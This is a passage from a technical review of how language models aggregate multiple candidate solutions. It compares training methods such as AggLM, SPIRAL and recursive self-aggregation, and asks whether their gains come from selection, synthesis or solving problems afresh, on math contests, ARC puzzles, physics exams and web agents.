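| Aggregation only, fixed candidates | 47.8 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 52.2 |
| Both, each rewarded by pass@1 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 49.3 | 58.7 |
| ParaGator | 53.8 | 61.4 | 48.3 | 58.1 |

A model trained only to solve problems scores higher after aggregation than one trained only to aggregate, by 1.9 points on the contests and 4.9 on PrincipiaBench. A higher score after aggregation may therefore reflect better problem solving rather than better aggregation.

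On PrincipiaBench, ParaGator does slightly worse than the version that uses pass@1 for both tasks. On the contests it leads by 2.4 points, but mainly because of AIME, where it scores 71.2% against 64.2%, or about two more problems out of 30. The evidence for the pass@k reward is therefore weaker here than in the experiment with the base model. Neither table includes majority voting, so we can't tell how much of any version's gain a simple count would have achieved.

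### SPIRAL and credit for useful candidates

SPIRAL, which Hamid and colleagues developed at Stanford, scores each candidate by what the aggregator achieves with it, so a wrong candidate can earn credit for containing the step another attempt needed. A pass@k reward can't give that credit.

For each problem, the model writes eight candidates. SPIRAL draws four different sets of four from them, and the model writes four aggregated answers for each set. The score of a set $G$ is the share of its aggregated answers that are correct, $\hat f(G)$. Its advantage is this score minus the average over the four sets, $\bar f$. A candidate $y$ then receives the average advantage of the sets that contain it, which Hamid and colleagues call the marginal set advantage:

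$$A_{\text{marg}}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(y)|}\sum_{G \ni y}\big(\hat f(G) - \bar f\big),$$

where $\mathcal{G}(y)$ is the collection of drawn sets that contain $y$.

Suppose the four sets score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for an average of 0.5. A candidate that appears in the set scoring 0.75 and in one of those scoring 0.5 has an advantage of 0.125. Training makes that candidate more likely because of this advantage, which doesn't depend directly on whether the candidate's own answer was correct.

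This credit is a noisy measure of any single candidate's value. All four candidates in a successful set share its advantage, so a useless candidate gets credit for appearing beside a correct one. Each candidate appears in only two sets on average, and about 6% appear in none, so they don't affect the update. The errors should average out over many problems.

The aggregated answers get a simpler advantage, their reward minus the average for the same set. As in GRPO, this advantage is zero if all the answers for a set succeed or all fail. With four answers per set and a recovery rate of 5.9%, only about 22% of all-wrong sets would produce at least one success. A set with no successes can still affect the candidates, because its score counts against them when other sets do better.

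#### How SPIRAL compares with GRPO and voting

Hamid and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with SPIRAL and with ordinary GRPO, allowing both methods the same number of tokens per problem. GRPO used 12 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens each. SPIRAL used eight candidates and 16 aggregated answers, each up to 4,096 tokens long.

The SPIRAL and GRPO models performed about equally on a single attempt, even with a larger token limit, and also under majority voting. SPIRAL was ahead on pass@k, in the best case matching GRPO with about one-eleventh as many attempts. It was also ahead when each model repeatedly aggregated its own candidates in groups of four, where its largest lead was 13.5% according to the text and 15% according to the abstract. SPIRAL also did better with repeated aggregation than with majority voting over the same number of initial attempts.

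SPIRAL and GRPO did equally well on single attempts, so SPIRAL probably did not simply become a better solver. Its higher pass@k suggests that its candidates were more varied, which fits the finding that they kept more randomness during training. Some of the gain may also come from better aggregation, since GRPO never trained its model to aggregate. Swapping the two models' candidates would separate these causes. If the GRPO model did almost as well with SPIRAL's candidates, most of the gain would come from the candidates.

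The training prompt and length limits discourage fresh solves. Hamid and colleagues prompt the model to audit each candidate and combine only the valid parts, so that it doesn't write an independent attempt. The 4,096-token limit also discourages fresh solves, because those from the same starting model averaged about twice that length in Farmanfarmaian's experiment. SPIRAL also gives no positive credit to correct answers beyond a target length, which must lie below the limit. Yet Hamid and colleagues want an aggregator that starts again when no candidate is promising.

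But the length limit applies to the candidates too, and the prompt warns that some may be cut off. An aggregator can therefore earn a reward by finishing an attempt that ran out of tokens, which is synthesis only in a weak sense.

### Training for recursive self-aggregation

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, used a simpler method. They added aggregation prompts to ordinary reinforcement learning data. Each of these prompts contained a problem and four candidate solutions from the model before this training. The model had to solve the problem from scratch in half of the training prompts and aggregate candidates in the other half, with the same reward for both.

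The starting model was again Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The training data contained 16,000 mathematics problems and about 12,000 puzzles of six kinds, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The training algorithm compared each output's reward with the average for the other outputs on the same prompt, so here too the model learned nothing from groups in which every output had the same reward.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a second model on the same problems without the aggregation prompts, which is a good control for extra practice at solving. They then tested both trained models and the untrained one on AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, LiveCodeBench and two sets of puzzles, using repeated aggregation with groups of four candidates.

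The model trained only to solve problems did worse than the untrained model on four of the five tests. The model trained on both kinds of prompt beat the problem-only model on all five, and beat the untrained model on every test except AIME. So training that included aggregation prompts helped more than the same amount of ordinary training.

The model improved on LiveCodeBench even though its training data contained no programming problems. Programs rarely match exactly, so counting votes helps little there, and the model must have learned something besides voting. It may have learned to check and select candidates, to repair them, or to write more useful ones, since the trained model also generated the candidates.

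The harm from ordinary training conflicts with the results of Aggarwal and colleagues, who also started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 but found that training in solving alone raised contest accuracy after aggregation from 51.4% to 58.8%. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leaves a model poorly prepared for prompts full of candidate solutions, but this may depend on the training details. Aggarwal and colleagues penalised this version for drifting too far from the original model, whereas Venkatraman and colleagues did not, and such drift could make unfamiliar prompts harder to handle. The studies also used different training problems and numbers of aggregation rounds, so the cause of the conflict is uncertain.

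### What each comparison can separate

Aggregated answers can improve because of better candidates, better selection, synthesis, or better problem-solving by the aggregator itself. A comparison can separate these causes only if it holds some of them fixed. The most important measurements for synthesis are accuracy on sets where every candidate is wrong and the trained model's accuracy when it sees no candidates.

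| Training | What the most useful comparison changes | Accuracy on all-wrong sets | Trained model without candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggLM | The aggregator, with the same candidates | One example, no rate | Yes, for the version trained on both tasks |
| PaCoRe | The whole system | A rising curve | No |
| ParaGator | The reward for candidates | No | Yes, averaged over all problems |
| SPIRAL | Candidates and aggregator together | No | In figures, averaged over all problems |
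| Recursive self-aggregation | The addition of aggregation prompts | No | No figures in the text |

AggLM provides the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning improves how an aggregator uses a given set of candidates, and ParaGator the clearest evidence that it can also improve the candidates. Both results are compatible with an aggregator that only selects one of the candidates, and no study in the table reports both measurements on the same sets in which every candidate is wrong.

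Measuring both at intervals during training would distinguish the remaining explanations. A model learning to select should improve on sets with one correct candidate but not on all-wrong sets. A model learning to use wrong candidates should become more accurate than its own fresh solves. Farmanfarmaian's untrained 4B model started 12 points behind its fresh solves, so a trained version could improve considerably on all-wrong sets just by no longer being misled.

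## Repeated rounds of aggregation

An aggregator can process only as many candidates as fit in its prompt, and in a single pass it can combine them only once. Repeating the step eases both limits, because the aggregated answers become the candidates for another round. Over several rounds, one solution can incorporate useful steps from many attempts, but it can also pick up their mistakes.

### Recursive self-aggregation

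Venkatraman and colleagues published recursive self-aggregation (RSA) in September 2025. It works as follows:

1. The model attempts the problem $N$ times. These attempts form the first population.
2. The system draws $N$ random groups of $K$ candidates from the population. The groups can overlap.
3. For each group, the model reads the problem and the $K$ candidates and writes one new solution. The $N$ new solutions replace the old population.
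4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds, then returns a random member of the last population.

The main experiments use $N = 16$, $K = 4$ and $T = 10$. After one round, each solution draws on four of the original attempts. After two rounds, it can draw on all 16, although no prompt contains more than four solutions. The prompt includes instructions to combine useful ideas and to try a different strategy if every candidate is wrong, so the model may solve the problem from scratch in any call.

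These are the scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, in percent:

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench-v6 | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| One solution revised for ten rounds | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Voting over 160 attempts | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| One aggregation of four candidates | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| RSA | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

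Majority voting uses 160 attempts to match RSA's ten rounds of 16 solutions. This equalises the number of solutions written but not the amount of input, since every RSA call after the first population also includes four whole solutions in its prompt. RSA is slower because each round must wait for the previous one.

RSA beat voting by about one and a half problems out of 30 on AIME and by nearly four on HMMT, which is harder to dismiss. A vote over 160 attempts should be close to the best that voting can do, so RSA must have reached the right answer on several HMMT problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. Voting did slightly better than RSA on SuperGPQA, which is multiple-choice.

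Some of the gain on HMMT comes from revision alone. When the model revised a single solution ten times without seeing other candidates, it beat majority voting by 4.2 points. RSA added another 8.4 points on HMMT and 19.9 on AIME, so reading several candidates also helps. In a separate comparison of group sizes, going from one candidate to two gave the largest improvement, and going beyond three gave little further benefit on most tasks.

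### The divisor-sum example

Venkatraman and colleagues illustrate one aggregation step with the problem of finding the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. The aggregated solution factorises 9! as $2^7 \cdot 3^4 \cdot 5 \cdot 7$. A divisor ending in 1 can't be even or a multiple of 5, so it must have the form $3^b \cdot 7^c$. Of the ten such numbers, only 1, 21 and 81 end in 1, and their sum is 103.

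The researchers trace the steps of the aggregated solution to different candidates. The factorisation uses Legendre's formula, which gives the power of each prime in a factorial. Only the second candidate mentions the formula by name. The observation that rules out even divisors comes from the fourth candidate. That candidate also left out the factor 7 for a while, but the aggregated solution includes it from the start. The aggregated solution also arranges the ten numbers in a table, which no candidate did.

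This is a plausible case of step reuse, but it doesn't establish synthesis. The published excerpts leave out the candidates' final answers, so one candidate may already have reached 103. The steps are also standard, and the model could have found them by itself.

### How a minority answer can take over

Selection alone can produce large gains over several rounds. Let $p$ be the share of correct candidates in the population. When $p$ is small, a group of $K$ contains one correct candidate with probability of about $Kp$ and seldom contains more. If the aggregator returns the correct answer from such a group with probability $A(1)$, and never finds it when the whole group is wrong, the share after one round is roughly

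$$p' \approx K\,A(1)\,p.$$

The correct answer spreads if $A(1)$ is greater than $1/K$, the accuracy of choosing at random. With groups of four, the aggregator only has to pick out a lone correct candidate more than a quarter of the time. Farmanfarmaian measured a rate of 67% for the same 4B model, although that is an average over many problems and includes some cases where the model solved the problem anew.

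Suppose two of 16 candidates are correct, and the aggregator succeeds on 60% of groups with one correct candidate, 90% of groups with two, and all groups with more. These rates are close to GSR's on AIME24. The expected share of correct candidates rises from 12.5% to about 28%, 55%, 84% and 98% over four rounds. If the aggregator only voted, and the wrong candidates all agreed, the expected share would drop to 2.5% after one round.

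Chance matters when the correct answer is rare. If only one of 16 candidates is correct, the first round would produce no correct candidates about 7% of the time even with a 60% success rate, and about 36% of the time with random choice.

In this model, a population with no correct candidate can never gain one. Accuracy therefore rises and levels off at or slightly below the pass@N of the first population.

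### The first-round ceiling

Venkatraman and colleagues found roughly this pattern. On the two mathematics contests, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate stayed fairly stable from round to round, while average accuracy rose towards that share. On LiveCodeBench the share fell by 6% to 8%, so some problems that had a correct program in an earlier round no longer had one.

The paper describes pass@N as an upper bound on accuracy. This is true by definition within any one round, because a population's average accuracy can't exceed the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. The two figures also meet, as they must once all the candidates agree. The more informative result is that pass@N did not rise much on mathematics. It would have risen more if later rounds had often solved problems that the first population missed.

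Aggarwal and colleagues ran repeated aggregation with untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and average accuracy in later rounds never exceeded the first round's pass@4. They conclude that the model can't build correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the shorter web account, Facebook Research adds that aggregation can't recover much if the first candidates are poor.

Their temperature experiment fits this view. Raising the sampling temperature increased both pass@4 and accuracy after aggregation, but each by only about one problem out of 90.

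The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. If aggregation lost a correct answer on 10% of problems and synthesised one on 5%, accuracy would still be below the ceiling. The same 4B model also combined numbers from two wrong candidates in Farmanfarmaian's artificial task, so it has some ability to synthesise. The results suggest that any synthesis on contest problems was too rare to outweigh the losses.

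#### What crossing the ceiling would prove

Some of Aggarwal and colleagues' trained models do cross the line. These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks for versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, in percent:

| Training | First-round pass@4 | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 14.3 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| Solving only | 33.6 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| Aggregation only, fixed candidates | 27.4 | 25.5 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
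| ParaGator | 37.2 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 34.0 |

The version trained only to aggregate finishes 4.0 points above its first-round pass@4 and ends above that score on all four benchmarks. The untrained base model gets worse with every round, so repetition helps only if the aggregator is already good enough.

A score above pass@4 doesn't rule out selection. Aggarwal and colleagues generated 32 solutions per problem, and if later rounds drew on all of them, the ceiling for selection would be pass@32. On HMMT, this version scored 12.1% after a single round, above the pass@4 of 9.0%. Selection couldn't explain that if each prompt held four candidates, but the difference is only about one problem out of 30.

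Even results above the true ceiling could come from the model solving problems from scratch. This can happen in a single pass, and repeated rounds make it more likely. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem from scratch. A round of 16 calls then produces at least one correct solution about 15% of the time, and ten rounds do so about 80% of the time. Later rounds can spread that solution by selection. A fair control would add 16 fresh attempts to the pool in each round, instead of 16 aggregated ones, and let the same model select among them. Farmanfarmaian's fresh-solve comparison covers only a single pass.

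*Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how hard these cases are to interpret. In the paper's system, several reviewers read a pool of proposals and write new solutions, which become the next pool, until all the reviewers agree. The task in the example is to count the ways to place white and black chips on a 5 × 5 grid so that all the chips in any row or column have the same colour and no chip can be added without breaking that rule. The correct answer is 902. The four reviewers answered 1024, 13806, 1024 and 122 in the first round, and 902, 1024, 902 and 1024 in the second. In the third round, all four answered 902.

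Wen and colleagues present this as a recovery from proposals that were all incorrect. But one first-round reviewer lists 902, the right answer, among the proposed counts it rejects, so the original proposals apparently included it.

The first-round solutions contain the pieces of a correct argument. The two that answer 1024 show correctly that no row or column can be empty. The one that answers 13806 is right to require that the rows and columns use the same set of colours, and along the way it computes 902 as the count with no empty rows or columns. Combining these gives the right answer, and a second-round reviewer that did so would have synthesised it. However, one successful reviewer's published working starts by deriving the colour rules from the problem statement, so that reviewer may have solved the problem from scratch.

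### Whether the rounds follow the first majority

If every candidate tended to adopt the most common answer, repeated rounds would be a slow way of voting. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of agents that don't hold the majority answer. Each of them reads $k$ others and has a chance $\alpha$ of switching for every majority answer it sees, while agents in the majority never switch. In a large group, the share after one round is

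$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon\,(1-\alpha+\alpha\varepsilon)^k.$$

With $k = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, a minority answer with a 40% share shrinks to about 22%, 10% and 4% after one, two and three rounds, whether or not it is correct. RSA's HMMT result doesn't fit these assumptions, because correct answers overtook more common wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues also found that the majority can change after review. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 25 proposals per problem, then 25 reviews of those proposals. More than half of the proposals were correct on 76.7% of AIME 2024 problems, and more than half of the reviews were correct on 90.0%, a net gain of four problems. With repeated rounds, accuracy reached 93.3%. Across ten runs per problem, the system usually solved a problem every time or never, so unanimous agreement isn't a reliable sign that the answer is right.

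Studies of multi-agent debate are less encouraging. Unlike an RSA aggregator, each model in a debate has its own answer to defend or revise after reading the others. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups that started mostly wrong settled on a wrong answer, and increasing the group from six to 24 agents didn't help. A correct minority lost 71% to 100% of the time, although only five to 21 questions were suitable for this test.

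Groups can also abandon a correct majority. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares three-round debates with models that check their own work alone. For the model Ministral, checking alone succeeded where debate failed on 100 problems. On 56 of these, most of the agents were right after the first round of debate. For Qwen, the share of problems with at least one correct agent fell from 66.3% to 64.5% between the second and third rounds, so on some problems the last round left no agent with the correct answer.

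*PRISM* (2026) reports a similar problem in systems that refine a population of solutions. The share of correct candidates often fluctuated between rounds and sometimes fell overall. RSA improved more steadily, but its accuracy on one set of puzzles declined after the fifth round.

Venkatraman and colleagues tracked diversity on AIME 2025 by measuring the average distance between vector representations of the solutions. Diversity rose sharply after the first aggregation and then declined steadily. It declined further with larger groups, which mix the population faster. This measure reflects differences in wording and method as well as in answers, so it can't show whether a correct minority grew or disappeared. Counting the solutions that give each answer in every round would show this.

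### How bad candidates spread

A bad candidate can spread in the same way as a good one. When the aggregator combines candidates in groups of four, any feature found in only one of the four tends to become more common if the aggregator adopts it more than a quarter of the time.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) tested RSA with GPT-OSS-20B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, using populations of 8, 32 and 128 candidates for up to ten rounds and averaging over eight runs. Accuracy improved over the rounds, but it ended 6 points lower with 128 candidates than with 8, despite about 16 times as much compute. The larger population contained a correct program more often, so the gap between accuracy and pass@N grew from about 12 points to 26.

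Venkatraman and colleagues found that larger populations generally help, with small drops at the largest sizes on two tasks. They suggest that a large population needs more rounds to mix. Too few rounds are unlikely to explain the 6-point loss, because accuracy in the larger populations had levelled off by the end.

Buvanesh and colleagues closely examined one problem that required a complete Python program in a single reply. The model sometimes tried to call an outside tool to test its code, which the testing system didn't support, and 95% of the replies with these calls scored zero. With 128 candidates, such replies grew from 5.8% of the first population to 40% of the last, but they remained rare with eight candidates.

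Chance probably explains part of this difference. At a rate of 5.8%, a population of eight starts with no tool-call replies about 62% of the time, and a single one can easily die out. A population of 128 starts with about seven on average.

To limit the spread, Buvanesh and colleagues had the model score the candidates in random groups of four after each round, and built the next round's groups from the top-scoring half. On this one problem, tool-call replies almost disappeared and final accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. Pruning must also have removed some ordinary wrong programs, because without it only about 63% of the final replies that had no tool call were correct.

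With pruning, larger populations scored higher across the whole benchmark, reversing the original trend. Buvanesh and colleagues present tool calls as one cause of the original 6-point decline, but they don't estimate how much tool calls contributed.

Pruning works only as well as the model's judgement. Let $r$ be the chance that the model scores a particular wrong solution at least as high as a particular correct one. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error into two parts:

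$$r = r^2 + r(1-r).$$

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. Averaging more scores reduces the variance by making the ranking more consistent. But if the model usually prefers the wrong solution, averaging makes that mistake more certain. After 20 rounds of scoring, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the ranking error across two models and three benchmarks.

Comparing candidates side by side can remove some of this bias. On one HMMT problem, 45 of 128 attempts gave the correct answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576 because they assumed that three positive numbers were all greater than 1. The model gave one of these wrong solutions 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when scoring it alone, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials when scoring it in random groups of four. In one of those groups, a correct solution led the model to notice the false assumption. If every group had contained only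 the common wrong answer, the model would have had no correct solution to compare it with.

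## Larger models and tasks without countable votes

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, solving contest problems with short answers. Wang and colleagues found that the refinement gap grows with model size, which suggests that larger models may judge candidates better. Larger models also solve more problems unaided, which makes it harder to tell whether they synthesized the candidates or solved the problem from scratch.

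### A trillion-parameter model

Aggarwal and colleagues tested untrained aggregation on Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open Moonshot AI reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. Aggregation beat both single attempts and majority voting on AIME, HMMT, BRUMO and IMO-AnswerBench, as it did for two 4-billion-parameter models. The paper shows the scores only in a bar chart without numbers, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

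The result suggests that the large model does more than count votes, but it provides little evidence about synthesis, because Aggarwal and colleagues plotted the selection ceiling for the two small models and not for Kimi. They also take the result as a sign that their training would help larger models, but that doesn't follow, because a model that already selects well without training may have less to gain from it.

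Kimi also has a Heavy Mode, which runs eight attempts at once and then "reflectively aggregates all outputs", according to NVIDIA's developer page *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, the model scores 44.9% with tools and 51.0% in Heavy Mode, according to a related NVIDIA page, *kimi k2 thinking*. Comparing Heavy Mode with single attempts can't show whether the higher score comes from merging, voting, selection or using eight times as much compute.

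The aggregator probably can't read every attempt in full. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a context length of 256,000 tokens for its tests and a limit of 96,000 thinking tokens on the exam without tools. Eight attempts of that length would total 768,000 tokens, three times the context length.

In two other experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions whose answers are mathematical objects, such as matrices. Accuracy fell by roughly 10% to 20%, even for large models. In one example, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the ten options and answered incorrectly without them. A large model might use candidate answers in the same way when aggregating, working backwards from each until it finds one that fits. It would then be selecting carefully, but without using any of the candidates' reasoning.

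They also trained judges to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, showing them one solution at a time. Training raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge by 10 points but barely changed that of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Toshniwal and colleagues successfully trained a 1.7-billion-parameter selector, but it compares candidates side by side. Results from small models may therefore understate how well larger models can select, at least when they judge each solution on its own.

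### New grids for ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver gets two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid. Grids match exactly or not at all, so votes are still countable.

The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* uses three leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. They write up to 29 candidates for each test grid, working from text, from images or through code. Three GPT-5.2 judges then read all the candidates, and each proposes two grids, which may be grids that no candidate gave. The paper reports how many of the 167 public test grids the judges gained over voting, with and without new grids, which gives these totals:

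| Method, with two guesses | Grids solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Voting (the two most common grids) | 120 | 71.9% |
| Judges, selection only | 127 | 76.0% |
| Judges, new grids allowed | 128 | 76.6% |
| Perfect selection | 144 | 86.2% |

This is one of the few published comparisons that distinguish selecting an existing answer from producing a new one, and selection accounts for seven of the eight extra grids. Extra compute is unlikely to explain the gain, because judging took 13% of the total cost, and the same money would have bought only about four more candidates per grid, which would seldom change a vote. However, the totals come from a single run, on puzzles that the author had also used to tune the system.

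In one of the seven gains, a majority vote would have failed because twelve candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. The judges identified that the candidates shared the same basic rule but differed on how it applied at the border, and used the two allowed guesses to cover both readings. On a different puzzle, a judge cited the agreement of most of the 29 candidates on one grid and discarded the outliers, which included the correct answer. The same judges can evidently reason about a minority answer on one puzzle and follow the majority on another.

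The judges proposed new grids 17 times. They solved one of the 23 test grids on which every candidate was wrong. In that puzzle, T-shaped arrows inside coloured "rooms" show which neighbouring room to recolour. The paper describes the judge as combining candidates that had each understood a different part of the rule. But according to the published excerpt, two identical solutions had the whole rule, so the judge may have taken their rule and applied it more accurately, which would still count as synthesis.

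A judge could also have found the correct answer by solving the puzzle from scratch. Three judges each read 23 all-wrong sets, for a total of 69 readings, so a 1.5% chance of doing this per reading would be enough to produce about one success. The paper lists several experiments that its author couldn't afford, including one that would show the judges the grids without the working. Until someone runs it, the gain from selection doesn't prove that the judges needed the candidates' reasoning.

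### Merging solutions to a physics exam

*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. Huang ran the agent five times, graded the solutions by hand and gave full marks every time. Google released the model seven months after the exam, so the model may have seen the problems in training.

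For each part of Problem 2, the model writes four solutions. It merges the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then merges the two results. The merging prompt is an instruction to review both solutions, find any errors and write a correct solution. Huang compares this method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, but the comparison comes from outside both companies and doesn't establish how either product combines its attempts.

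Most of the errors Huang found were in two parts, each of which had 5 wrong answers among the 20 original solutions. The correct answer to one part is a force that pushes a mass away from its starting point. All five wrong solutions had an extra minus sign, so the force pulled the mass back, as a spring would. In the next part, five solutions copied the earlier result with an added minus sign. The agent's final solutions all had the right sign.

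Selection is enough to explain this. If the errors fell at random across the runs, there is a 99% chance that every set of four contained at least one correct solution. Huang reports that whenever the model merged a solution with the right sign and one with the wrong sign, it kept the right sign. Voting would probably have done worse, because the wrong solutions agreed with each other. Two errors in a set of four would have tied the vote, so the chance of getting all ten sets right would have been about 15%.

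Huang presents merging mainly as a way to correct errors, since spotting the wrong solution in a conflicting pair is easier than finding an error in a single solution. Buvanesh and colleagues' HMMT example, where side-by-side scoring exposed a false assumption, supports this. But Huang didn't compare merging with voting, selection or more attempts, and didn't identify any case in which the agent reached a correct result that none of the four solutions contained.

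### Web agents

An agent that uses websites makes many decisions in a row, and a wrong click can ruin everything that follows. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, held a vote at every step. GPT-OSS-120B proposed several actions, another model grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and the agent took the most popular. They also tried an arbiter, a further call to GPT-OSS-120B that looks at the page and chooses one of the proposed actions. These are the shares of tasks completed, in percent:

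| Choice of action | WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no vote | 38.8 | 22.6 |
| Vote over 5 | 42.4 | 20.2 |
| Vote over 10 | 43.2 | 17.9 |
| Vote over 20 | 43.0 | 15.1 |
| 5 proposals, one arbiter | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| 5 proposals, vote of ten arbiters | 44.6 | 30.7 |

On Online-Mind2Web, more votes made the agent worse. The figures come from a single run graded by a language model, but the steady fall is unlikely to be chance. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar actions with different wording split the vote. Voting could also make the agent repeat its most likely mistake more reliably. The harm at each step could be small. Tasks take 17.4 steps on average, and if every step has to succeed, a drop in the per-step success rate from 91.8% to 89.7% would explain the whole decline.

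The arbiter's gain on Online-Mind2Web comes from selection, because the arbiter can't create a new action. Extra compute doesn't explain the gain, since the arbiter used only 8% more tokens than voting over the same five proposals. Recursive self-aggregation can create new actions, but it did no better than the simpler methods despite using up to 80 model calls per step. There is little to merge in two clicks on different buttons, so a single step may be a poor test of synthesis.

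The arbiter did worst when it overruled a strong majority. The success rate was 35.0% on tasks where it did so at least once and 46.9% on the rest. This may be because harder tasks lead to more overruling, but a further experiment suggests that overruling itself does harm. When Lee and colleagues called the arbiter only on steps where the votes were divided, success rose to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Those are the best results from several thresholds, and the average across all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%. AggLM's lead over voting was also largest where few candidates agreed.

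### Open-ended text

*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, November 2026) tested voting on requests such as brainstorming and creative writing. Three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each request. The voting method turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar vectors, and returns the most central answer in the largest group. A language model then scores that answer from 1 to 10.

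The method raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 10 to 29 percentage points over a single answer, but it raised scores on the 120 open-ended requests by at most 0.30 points out of 10. Universal self-consistency, in which the model itself picks the most consistent answer, raised scores by 0.33 points with eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B, but the gain disappeared with 64 answers. Returning the longest answer was no better than returning the first.

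Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the problem to the answers rather than the selectors. For Qwen2.5-3B, the largest group typically contained 97% of the answers, compared with 38% for the version without instruction training. Raising the sampling temperature produced more variety but lowered quality by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 points.

The study doesn't show that all the answers were equally good. Its two main selectors pick the most typical answer, and one designed to pick the best might have found a better answer. Scoring all 64 answers to each request would settle this by giving the selection ceiling, which is the score from always picking the best answer.

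The study also does not test synthesis. When a model answered "Should I buy a horse?" 64 times, all the answers fell into one group because they opened in the same way, but they listed different factors to consider. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their measure treats answers with the same form but different content as alike. For requests like this one, selecting a single answer may help little, while a synthesiser could combine the useful factors from several.

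### Testing for shortcuts when there is no single answer

When outputs have no short final answer, an evaluator needs another way to decide whether two of them count as the same. It can run programs on the same inputs and group those that behave alike. For mathematical objects, Aggarwal and colleagues ask a model whether each pair of answers is equivalent. These judgements can conflict. For example, the model may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Their procedure therefore drops a match between two answers if their comparisons with the other answers differ too often.

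Crude answer matching would distort the tests for shortcuts because it would treat equivalent answers as different, splitting votes and making copied answers look new. Aggarwal and colleagues examined 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer was correct, and found that o3 was right in 94% of them.

Selection and copying are easier to detect if the evaluator grades parts of each output, such as steps in a derivation, facts in a report or tests that a program passes. Let $S_i$ be the set of parts that candidate $i$ gets right. Selection can then score at most $\max_i |S_i|$, and merging existing parts can score at most $|\bigcup_i S_i|$. Suppose a physics problem has five marks and, of two candidates, one earns the first three and the other earns the first and fourth. Selection can score at most three and merging at most four. An aggregator that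 earns all five must have added something that neither candidate got right.

Grading by parts also creates a shortcut, because an aggregator could paste all the candidates together and get credit for every correct fact in them. To prevent this, the evaluator can deduct marks for false statements and limit the answer's length. The evaluator can also report the score of a simple concatenation as a baseline.

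A fresh solve remains a possible explanation for any score, including four marks out of five in the physics example. For graded outputs there is a simple limit on how often it can beat every candidate. If the same model makes one more attempt after $k$ others, all $k+1$ attempts are equally likely to be the best, so the new one beats all the others with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The aggregator in *KARL* beat all five attempts on 23.7% of PMBench questions, whereas another attempt of the same quality should do so on at most 16.7%. But the aggregator reads only the attempts' final answers, not their working, and it can search the documents again. Its advantage over a fresh attempt may therefore come from better-informed searching as well as from merging. Running it without the search tool would show how much merging achieves alone.

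Proofs need a stricter test because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. An aggregator can collect every correct step from two failed proofs and still have no valid way to join them. The evaluator must check the complete proof, by hand or with a formal proof checker. To test whether the aggregator used a particular lemma, the evaluator can remove that lemma from the candidates and measure how much less often it appears in the finished proofs.

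For agents, the evaluator can save the state of the task before a decision, try each proposed action from there, and compare how often the agent then succeeds. Grading only the completed task would mix the effect of one good choice with the effects of everything the agent did afterwards.

All these tests depend on the grader. Huang criticises earlier automatic evaluations of the physics exam that gave each part the higher of two scores, one for its final answer and one for its steps. Under that rule, an aggregator that copied a correct answer and attached faulty reasoning would get full marks. Huang also found an incorrect formula in the exam's official solutions, so a grader who followed them literally would have marked a correct step as an error.
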